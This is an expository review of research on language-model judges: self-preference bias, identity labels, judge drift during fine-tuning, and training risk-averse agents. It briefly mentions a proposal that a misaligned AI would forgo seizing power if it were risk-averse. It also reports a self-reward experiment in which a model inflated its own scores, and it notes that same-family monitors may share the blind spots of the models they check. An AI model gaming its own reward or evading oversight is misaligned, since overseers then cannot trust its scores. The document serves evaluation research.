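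Preference can also influence recognition. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that they often identify the text they prefer as their own. Their accuracy was close to perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model and below chance when it came from a stronger one, so a recognition score partly measures preference. Most of the models still did slightly better than chance when the other model was equally strong, so some of the recognition may be real. Fine-tuning three open models to identify their own text as theirs also made them rank their own answers higher in AlpacaEval, a standard set of user instructions. A shared prompt layout is a less convincing explanation for that result, because ranking several answers is a different task from identifying one's own text.

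Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for the true quality of each summary. They argued indirectly that quality could not fully explain self-preference, because two models' preferences for their own summaries often added up to more than 1. If A gives its own summaries 0.7 against B's, and B gives its own 0.5 against A's, they cannot both be right about quality. But the two models may just favor different styles. A model that favors short sentences will probably write them, and will then prefer its own summaries even without recognizing them as its own.

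### Subtracting quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for quality by comparing the judge with a panel of outside models, whose verdicts they call gold judgments. Write δ for how much better the judge's answer really is, in log-odds, and *b* for the judge's bias towards it. The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability. A biased judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*) and an unbiased one with probability σ(δ), so the correction is

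DBG = average of [ σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ) ],

where DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. In practice, the first term is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers. The second is the win rate that those answers get from a majority of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

The correction can change whether a judge appears to favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, if anything, slightly underrated its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Without the gold judges' figure, Qwen would have appeared mildly biased towards its own answers, because Llama gave them a win rate of only 50.0%.

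The three gold judges are imperfect. On 100 pairs that people also compared, the judges and people agreed 74 times, while chance would produce about 54 agreements. The overall win rates were still close, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. The judges are therefore good enough for estimating an average, unless they share a preference that people lack.

Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

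There are two problems with this conclusion. The first is that the same bias raises a low win rate more than a high one. If *b* is 1, a weak model's win rate rises from 10% to 23%, but a strong model's rises only from 90% to 96%.

The other problem is more serious. If a judge picks winners by flipping a coin, and its own answers are better 8% of the time, it will give itself a win rate of about 50% and get a DBG score of 42 points without favouring anyone. The smallest Qwen model's score is almost exactly what such a judge would get.

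### Judges that cannot tell which answer is better

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They began by splitting the gold-judge difference into two parts:

bias = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × (1 − *r*),

where *a* is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, *w* is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and *r* is how often it does so when its answer is better. The first part is credit the judge has not earned and the second is credit it fails to give itself. They focus on *w*, because self-preference does its damage when the judge's answer is worse.

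To find out what *w* would be without self-preference, they keep the question and the better answer, but replace the judge's own losing answer with a losing answer from another model. There is then no "self" in the comparison, though the question is just as hard. The *evaluator quality baseline* is the rate at which the judge votes for these other losing answers, and the estimated bias is

Δ = (votes for its own worse answer) − (votes for another model's worse answer).

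Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time and a comparable model's wrong answer 52% of the time. Only the 8-point difference could be self-preference, because the judge makes the other errors even when another model wrote the answer. If half of the judge's answers deserve to win and it picks those 90% of the time, the gold-judge difference is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 points. The possible self-preference accounts for only 0.5 × 0.08, or 4 of those 25 points.

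Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to several datasets, including the one Chen and colleagues had released. The results for the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval reverse the earlier conclusion about size.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
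| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chooses between answers as if at random. The largest model chooses the wrong answer least often, but when it does, whether it wrote that answer seems to matter much more.

The paper's headline claim is that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 of its 54 tests, leaving out four on news summaries. It is easy to misread because Roytburg and colleagues count every vote for the judge's own worse answer as measured self-preference. A judge that flips a coin therefore starts at 50%, which leaves room for a large reduction. The judge in the 60-and-52 example gets a reduction of 87% but still leans 8 points towards itself.

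In those 50 tests, judges voted for their own worse answers about 39% of the time on average and for other models' worse answers about 34% of the time, a gap of around 5 percentage points. The gap varied widely. On MMLU, the exam mentioned earlier, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, while the small Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own 13 points less often.

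About half of the tests stopped being statistically significant, but that does not mean half of the judges are unbiased, because some tests were very small. For example, Qwen2.5 7B kept 9.4 points on a set of maths problems, but only 29 of its wrong answers were available, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance.

The four tests on news summaries used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same two collections as Panickssery and colleagues. Both models voted for other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. This counts against the original finding but does not refute it. "Worse" means only that GPT-5 preferred the other summary in the pair, and the replacement summaries may have lost more narrowly than the judge's own.

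The method's weak point is that it matches answers only by whether they lose. A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging. If it calculated 42, it will tend to favour any answer that ends in 42, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that shared mistakes do not explain all of the remaining self-preference.

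### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

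Each of the 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. Let ρ be the share of pairs in which the model picks its own answer both times. For the baseline ρ₀, the researchers took pairs written by two other models, named one answer in advance as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest β of the 20 models, 0.307, because it picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a β close to zero.

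The researchers also checked whether each model could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven models got fewer than 80% of these easy cases right, so their β values mean little. Even among the 13 that passed, only three were within 0.08 of neutral. Of the rest, six favoured themselves and four favoured others.

The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues claim. Either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target, so ρ₀ is on average half the share of pairs in which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. This makes it a good correction for position bias, but it cannot remove a preference for some style, because that preference helps the target in some pairs and hurts it in others. If LongCat writes in a style that every judge prefers, its β will be high even if it doesn't favor answers because they are its own. One way to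 check this is to measure how often the other 19 judges pick LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

The standard for "equally good" is also loose. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that counts as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable given that the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

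Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the self-favouring models. They had the judge choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer that won on most of these criteria was preferred. This cut β by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help.

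### Shared taste and familiarity

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* includes the kind of check that the LongCat result lacks, though for older models. In the experiments it re-analyses, five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five models chose between each description and one written by a person. The analysis splits the rate at which model *j* picks text written by model *i* into separate parts:

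*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ (only when *i* = *j*),

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how attractive model *i*'s text is to everyone, *b*ⱼ is how much model *j* likes model-written text in general, and γ is the extra preference for its own.

All five models strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, picking them between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked them only 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would probably have shown an effect of 5 points, but they cannot rule out a smaller one.

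Familiarity is one possible explanation for these preferences. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually among the most predictable to it, so a judge with this bias would appear to prefer its own answers even if it couldn't recognise them as its own.

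Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. After this rewriting, the DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Training two different models on the same conversations also reduced both models' scores. But the rewriting may also have hidden differences in quality, and because the DBG score partly reflects guessing, it is weak evidence about what causes self-preference.

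### "Your own" and "another model's"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' writing style from the answers being judged. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, covering events, characters, settings and style, and asked each model to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then scored the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no stories and chose every sentence from the same list, so the sets contained none of the models' own phrasing. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

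In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its sets highly. The researchers then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each author's quality, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. After these changes, the average preference for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

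Leaving out those two judges matters because the estimate with all ten was 0.18 points. As in the coin-flipping problem, a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will seem too generous to its own sets if the other judges think those sets are poor. A second analysis kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect differ between them. It found no significant blind preference on average, but the effect varied considerably between judges (a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality scored), so some models may still have one.

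For the second round, Chae and colleagues matched each judge's own sets with sets by other models to which it had given almost the same score. They showed the judge each set twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

| Who chose the set | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
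| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points, while the true author had almost no effect. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both.

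The 0.43-point gap is reliable because both versions have similar kinds of label. It is less certain how much of the gap comes from raising the score and how much from lowering it, because the blind prompt had no neutral label, such as "a language model's selection", as a baseline.

The researchers repeated the experiment with full research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, mostly through novelty and excitement, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Generosity alone would not explain that drop. A judge may expect its own proposals to be, for example, original but impractical, and score proposals with that label accordingly.

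### Telling a model that it is someone else

The labels in that study did not name any models. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used real names in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* and changed which one the model identified as its own. They gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "peace" and "agony", and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each word.

On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o answered in GPT's favour for 98% of the words. Through the API, where no system prompt identified the model, it did so for 53%, close to chance. The figure rose to 94% when the researchers added one line to the system prompt identifying GPT-4o as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini.

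The preference also extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words when named "ChatGPT" and for 10% when named "Gemini". In the same comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google for 85% of the words when named "Gemini" and for 44% when named "ChatGPT", so it also switched sides, but only narrowly. Models even favoured "Kingo", a language model that does not exist, after the researchers told them that this was their name.

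Lehr and colleagues argue that the models are not just playing a part, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. They also found that the line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name is not enough to create one. The neutrality test is weaker evidence than they suggest, since a model can try to be fair and still answer as the character it has been given. For anyone measuring preferences, it matters more that one line in the system prompt can reverse the answer than whether the model is playing a part.

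As in the earlier test of apologies, even a slight preference can decide every choice, so these percentages exaggerate how strong the preference is. The effect was much smaller when the models had facts to weigh. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who had praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and a similar candidate who had praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. Across similar tests involving candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the side that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 cases.

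Labels do not always have this effect. Panickssery and colleagues had already swapped the names on summaries, and GPT-4's score for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. A label probably matters most when the judge has little other information.

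### How large is the bias?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* is also the best recent evidence that self-preference remains under careful measurement. It holds each answer fixed and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the ranks given by outside judges. In one test, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and the gap remained after adjusting for position and for each judge's leniency.

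Even with that comparison, the judge may rank its own answer higher because it agrees with the content. A model that recommends a particular drug presumably rates that recommendation highly, and it would do the same if another model had made it. It would help to compare how the judge ranks its own answer with how it ranks another model's answer that gives the same advice, to separate agreement from a preference for its own answers.

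Self-preference is mostly measurement error in weak judges, whose votes for their own bad answers are largely guesses. That explanation is less convincing for stronger judges. Several of the more capable judges in Roytburg and colleagues' tests still showed 10 to 20 points of self-preference, and an average near zero can hide models that lean in opposite directions, as Yang and colleagues' 20 models seem to. It is reasonable to expect a bias of a few points in a blind comparison, but an untested judge could have a much larger one, and the bias may not favour the judge's own answers.

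### What this means for stated preferences

Most questions about a model's preferences don't ask it to grade its own text, so blind self-preference rarely affects them. Labels are a bigger concern, because researchers may ask a model about its own future, its maker or its successor, and each of those options carries a "self" label by design. The earlier questions about whether a model should be replaced are a clear example.

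Reassigning the model's identity can show how much the label contributes to its preference. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would rather see OpenAI or Google make the next big medical discovery. The model picks OpenAI 85% of the time when the system prompt identifies it as ChatGPT, and 35% of the time when the prompt identifies it as Gemini. The arithmetic is the same as for position bias. The log-odds are 1.73 and −0.62, so the preference for OpenAI apart from the assigned identity is their average, 0.56, or about a 64% chance of picking OpenAI. The effect of the assigned identity is half the difference, 1.18, which is about twice as large.

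Unlike position bias, a model's tendency to favour the company it believes made it may be part of what the researcher wants to know. Such a model has a stable preference, but for "my maker" rather than for OpenAI. These two preferences would lead to different behaviour if another company built a product on the model and renamed it. The test also depends on the model believing the false identity it is given, which a researcher should check by asking it who it is.

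The same concern applies to Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5 endorses its constitution. The model may endorse the document partly because it describes Claude and comes from Claude's maker, rather than because of the values in it. Anthropic could test this by showing the model the same text, presented as another company's plan for another model.

Self-preference in the narrower sense becomes a concern again when a model classifies its own free-form answers, for instance as "prefers A", "prefers B" or "neutral". In the earlier example, a subject replied that it would happily do either task, though the poem sounded fun. If the subject leans towards the poem, it may read that preference into the reply even if it doesn't recognise the words as its own, so removing the author's name would not prevent this. A second judge would help, and so would a version of the evaluator quality baseline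 in which the subject also classifies equally ambiguous replies from other models. If it labels 60% of its own ambiguous replies as favouring the poem, but only 52% of the other models' replies, the 8-point gap shows how much its labels may depend on who wrote the replies.

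## How fine-tuning changes what a judge prefers

Suppose a model gives its own answers an average score of 50 out of 100. After fine-tuning, it gives its new answers an average of 70. The answers may have improved, but the rise may also reflect *judge drift*, a change in a judge's preferences caused by further training or a new version. The fine-tuned model might give higher scores even to the answers it wrote before fine-tuning.

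### Splitting the change in two

To find out, the developer can have each version grade both sets of answers.

| | Graded by the old version | Graded by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's answers | 50 | 60 |
| New version's answers | 58 | 70 |

The old judge gives the new answers 8 points more than the old ones. Replacing the old judge with the new one then adds another 12 points:

(58 − 50) + (70 − 58) = 8 + 12 = 20.

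On this calculation, the subject's change accounts for 8 points and judge drift for 12. But the developer could equally well replace the judge first and the answers afterwards:

(60 − 50) + (70 − 60) = 10 + 10 = 20.

Now each accounts for 10 points. Neither order is more correct. The two orders give different results because the gap between the two sets of answers is 10 points under the new judge and only 8 under the old one.

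Self-preference could explain the discrepancy. If each version adds a bonus of *g* points to its own answers, the old judge understates the improvement *d* by *g* and the new judge overstates it by *g*. Solving *d* − *g* = 8 and *d* + *g* = 10 gives an improvement of 9 points and a bonus of 1. But the four scores also fit another explanation, that the new judge uses more of the scale and so gives more points for the same improvement.

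If a study reports only the 50 and the 70, readers can't tell how much of the change comes from better answers and how much from a changed judge. The developer therefore needs a *frozen judge*, one fixed version that grades the answers from both before and after training. The model from before fine-tuning can serve as this judge, but if it favours its own answers, it will hide some of the improvement, so a model from another family is safer. Downloadable weights also help, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

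Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting, but it can still be biased. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is true of a judge that adds 5 points to every answer, but a constant bias can also depend on something that training changes, such as length. If a judge adds 2 points per 100 words and training makes the answers 150 words longer, the score rises by 3 points because of length alone.

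Frozen judges also become outdated, since new models may write answers unlike any the judges have seen. Singh, Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuned judges as having a "shelf life" and examine future-proofing, among other aspects.

### When the subject makes the choice itself

The table works because a judge can grade answers that another version wrote. When a model chooses directly between the poem and the temperatures, its choice is both the behaviour and the judgement, so there is no separate answer to grade. Giving the same pair to the old version would only measure that version's preference again. The table is then reduced to two cells, one for before fine-tuning and one for after, and a researcher can see only the total change.

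In the notation used earlier, where *p* is the preference for an option and *b* is the pull of a feature that should not count, training changes the log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* by

(Δ*p*ᵢ − Δ*p*ⱼ) + (Δ*b*ᵢ − Δ*b*ⱼ).

A fine-tuned model might choose a poem-writing task more often because it has come to prefer writing poems, or because it now favours cheerful descriptions and that task has one. Rewriting the descriptions can help separate these explanations in a way that having an old judge reread the choices cannot.

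Position bias is easier to isolate because the researcher can swap the order. In the earlier example, the model chose the poem 90% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second. Suppose that after training these rates are 95% and 50%. The plain average falls from 75% to 72.5%, which looks like a weaker preference for poetry. But the average of the log-odds rises from 1.30 to 1.47, equivalent to a rise from 79% to 81%. If position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, the preference for poetry has grown slightly, and the plain average falls only because position bias has grown more.

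### Following judges through training

Judges can become more sensitive to position during training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from their untrained versions to the finished assistants. Training makes a model's writing more predictable, and they worried that it might also make the model prefer predictable writing. A trained judge would then reward the blandness that training produces.

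The model families were OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each began as a base model, trained only to continue text. Its developers then trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and to favour the better answer in ranked pairs (direct preference optimization, or DPO). OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The seven versions wrote 1,389 usable very short stories from ten prompts.

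Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability with a *surprise score*, the average of −ln(probability) over a story's tokens, where another model supplies the probabilities. The score fell from 2.105 for the Zephyr base model's stories to 1.581 for those from the SFT stage, which means the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. OLMo-2's stories also became less surprising, by 7% to 9%. For each family, a fixed model from the other family served as the reader that supplied the probabilities, so these figures are free of reader drift.

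To test the judges, the researchers kept the stories fixed and changed the judge. Each version of the judge compared the same 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, in both orders. They then estimated how the chance of picking a story changed with its surprise score, adjusting for length. A negative slope means that the judge favours predictable stories.

Each judge also had to pass a competence check, because a slope means little if the judge can't tell a story from nonsense. The judge chose between a story and the same words in random order, and passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time.

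| Judge | Prefers intact story when asked which is "better" | Prefers intact story when asked which is "more creative" | Slope on surprise, "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | +0.076 |

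Fine-tuning barely moves the slopes in the feared direction. OLMo-2's slope falls by 0.012 from the base version to the final one. The stories in an average pair differ by about 0.40 in surprise score, so this changes the judge's probability of choosing either story by only about half a percentage point. Zephyr's slope rises instead.

With only ten prompts, a somewhat larger drift could have gone unnoticed. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit on the drift at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the most mismatched pairs. The OLMo-2 base model's preference for predictable stories is only about 2.5 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

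Another weakness of the design is that the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training. Later stages produce more predictable stories, so a judge that dislikes predictable stories is hard to tell apart from one that dislikes later-stage stories. Adjusting for the stage reversed the sign of the slope for OLMo-2's DPO and final versions. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by making one Zephyr version write less predictably, but some of the resulting stories contradicted themselves, which a judge would be right to mark down. In one, a river disappeared from a map that had just shown it.

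In the competence check, every trained judge failed when asked which text was more creative, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the format was not the problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Most of the other trained judges tended to answer "A" in both orders. Changing "creative" to "better" restored good performance.

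The judges also became more sensitive to length and order. When asked about creativity, the OLMo-2 base model favoured a story twice as long by less than half a point, and the final version favoured it by about 7 points. For Zephyr, the advantage rose from about 8 points to 14. But when asked which story was better, OLMo-2 moved towards shorter stories, so a correction for length would need opposite signs for the two questions. Swapping the order of the stories shifted the OLMo-2 base model's creativity choices by 15 points on average and the final version's by 37.

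These are small models judging fiction, and larger assistants may not have the same trouble with "creative". The competence check would be easy to adapt for a preference study. Before and after fine-tuning, a researcher could ask the model to choose between a task description and a scrambled copy of it. If the fine-tuned model no longer reliably chose the readable description, changes in its other choices would be weak evidence about its preferences.

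No judge in this experiment evaluated stories from its own family, so the results do not show whether self-preference grew with training. It could grow even if a judge's liking for familiar text stayed constant, because each family's later stories were increasingly familiar to its trained model, relative to the base model.

### Training a judge's character, or its standards

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained language models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores. This is judge drift in its simplest form because the stories stayed the same, like the move from 50 to 60 in the first row of the opening table.

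Garg found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, which agrees with the modest self-preference in the best-controlled experiments. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a story were also no better at recognising that model's character. This counts against monitoring a model with a judge from its own family, because the judge may share the model's blind spots and showed no offsetting advantage on this test.

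The finding also shows why *Open Character Training* needed an outside judge, even though using GLM 4.5 Air introduced circularity. If each persona had judged itself, a model trained to be loving might have judged the same answers to be more loving.

Developers sometimes fine-tune a judge to correct its flaws. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it appears among many others. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 checked an answer recommending that a parent try melatonin for a 10-year-old. It found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it checked the full set of rules that included it. Further training made a judge more consistent. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, fine-tuning on experts' ratings improved a judge's assessment of critiques,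 mainly by helping it spot poor ones, many of which were written by models. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not merely learned to penalize a particular style.

Both changes are improvements, but scores from before and after them can't be compared directly. If the corrected judge penalizes violations that the old one missed, an unchanged subject will appear to have become worse. The developer has to regrade the old answers with the new judge before comparing scores. This regrading produces the 60 in the table.

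*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which the subject and judge were the same model, so both changed at every training step. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, answered questions that were mostly about itself, then chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Training used that number to reinforce the answer. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with quite different personas. One was a party loyalist, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another wrote that its draft deserved a "full Band 10/10".

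Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, but it shows that a rising self-assigned score would mean little, because a model might raise its score by announcing that its draft is perfect. A frozen copy of the original Qwen would at least have graded the answers by a fixed standard, though it was an odd judge too. When asked to rate 248 of its own answers before training, it gave a single number for only 71, and 42 of those were nines.

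### Training an attitude to risk

Risk attitudes are useful for studying trained preferences because researchers can define the target exactly. An agent is *risk averse* if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Under *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), the utility of gaining *x* dollars is

u(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*),

where a larger α means more caution. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble *X* is the sure amount that the agent considers equally good:

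CE(*X*) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−α*X*)],

where E is the average weighted by probability. Take a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, with α = 0.01. The average inside the logarithm is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about $38. The agent would therefore take the coin flip over a sure $37 but would prefer a sure $39, although the flip pays $50 on average.

"Constant" means that the answer doesn't depend on how much money the agent already has. The utility also has a ceiling of zero, so increasing an already large prize adds almost nothing. A coin flip between a prize and nothing is never worth more than −100 × ln 0.5, or about $69, however large the prize. A 10% chance of $100,000 is worth about $10.54.

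This indifference to jackpots is the reason to train a model to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill have proposed that a badly aligned AI system with such a utility would accept modest, reliable payment for cooperating, because a risky attempt to seize far more would not appeal to it much. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce this attitude. They wrote 12 constitutions of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each constitution also specified the CARA formula.

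The four trained models, two from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, had between 9 and 31 billion parameters. Each model answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its system prompt, computed its own probability for each token, and training moved the model towards those probabilities. The training questions excluded choices between two options with numerical probabilities, because the test consisted of those choices.

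Both Gemma models became almost as risk averse as their prompted teachers. The two Qwen models improved much less on the standard menus. But when the form of the test changed, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or requiring an action through a software tool, their best teacher-trained versions made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained directly on the menus did so 46% to 57% of the time. Choosing the best of 12 versions inflates the result, but luck would add only a few points to the gap. On Gemma, the menu-trained versions did as well as the teacher-trained ones or better.

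Some menus test the formula only loosely. In one, the first gamble has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, while the second has a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. CARA with α = 0.01 favours the first. But the certainty equivalents are −$69,803 and −$69,849, so under the formula both are almost equivalent to a certain loss of $70,000. A model could choose correctly just by picking the gamble with the lower chance of a loss.

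Gambles close to the point of indifference are more revealing. The trained version of the largest Gemma model was too cautious on all of them, because it had learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to avoid.

It is also unclear whether the models acquired a preference at all. The constitutions instruct them to write out the calculation before choosing, and describe α as "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me". A model that follows these statements may just be applying a formula on request, as it would to convert temperatures. The success on differently worded tests suggests something broader, but the models are trained to treat α as adjustable, which fits poorly with the idea of a preference as a stable disposition.

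#### Side effects and missing answers

Training also changed preferences that the researchers had not targeted. All four models became more likely to prefer smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as a side effect, but it may follow from the character they described. Later rewards are usually less certain, and an agent content with modest gains has less reason to wait. General ability changed little, and power-seeking changed somewhat.

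The researchers used three control constitutions to help separate the effects of risk aversion from those of training itself. One described a risk-neutral character, one a risk-seeking character, and one the keeper of a small-town mineral collection who never mentions risk. After training on the risk-averse constitution, both Qwen models scored lower on a measure of how decisively they chose between options, but the drop was no larger than under the controls. Without the controls, a researcher might have concluded that risk aversion makes models less decisive.

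A model that writes out a long calculation may reach its word limit before it names an option. Suppose a trained model finishes 80% of its answers and makes the cautious choice in 90% of those. Its rate of cautious choices is 90% if the researcher drops unfinished answers and 72% if they count as failures. If the untrained model finished every answer and chose cautiously 75% of the time, training would appear to make the model more cautious under the first method and slightly less cautious under the second. Studies of trained preferences should therefore report the finishing rate for each version. Kaplan reports it separately from the main results, and Dhoot and colleagues mark some results where they could read fewer than 95% of the answers.

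#### Targets that choices can identify

Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning directly targeted a single risk-aversion parameter. All 12 models they measured without this training were already risk averse to different degrees, so the fine-tuning adjusted an existing tendency. Its success shows that a developer can set the parameter, at least for choices between portfolios described by average return and variability. A model could match such targets without becoming more cautious in any other kind of decision, which is why it matters that Dhoot and colleagues changed the format.

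Buchanan and Foster also require a utility in which the difference between two options changes steadily with the risk parameter, because CARA utility can make an extremely cautious model look indifferent. Suppose a model chooses between a sure $50 and a coin flip that pays $20 or $100, and its log-odds of taking the sure amount are 20 times the difference in CARA utility. It takes the sure amount 43% of the time at α = 0.01 and 89% of the time at α = 0.05. At α = 0.2 the rate falls back to 55%, because both utilities are close to zero and so barely differ. A researcher who trained a model too far might therefore think the training had worn off.

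### Asking the trained model about itself

A quicker way to check a trained attitude, such as risk aversion, would be to ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that models have some ability to identify propensities they have learned. But a correct description may not come from introspection. Lindsey requires it also to be *grounded*, meaning that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, only because that statement was in its training data.

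The same problem applies to Dhoot and colleagues' models. The teacher's prompt included "I am risk-averse", so the trained model could have learned to repeat that description along with, or instead of, the behaviour. A better test would train the model only on choices between gambles, with no text about risk attitudes, and then ask it to describe itself. Training several copies towards different levels of α would show whether the descriptions vary with the behaviour, as they should if they are grounded in it.

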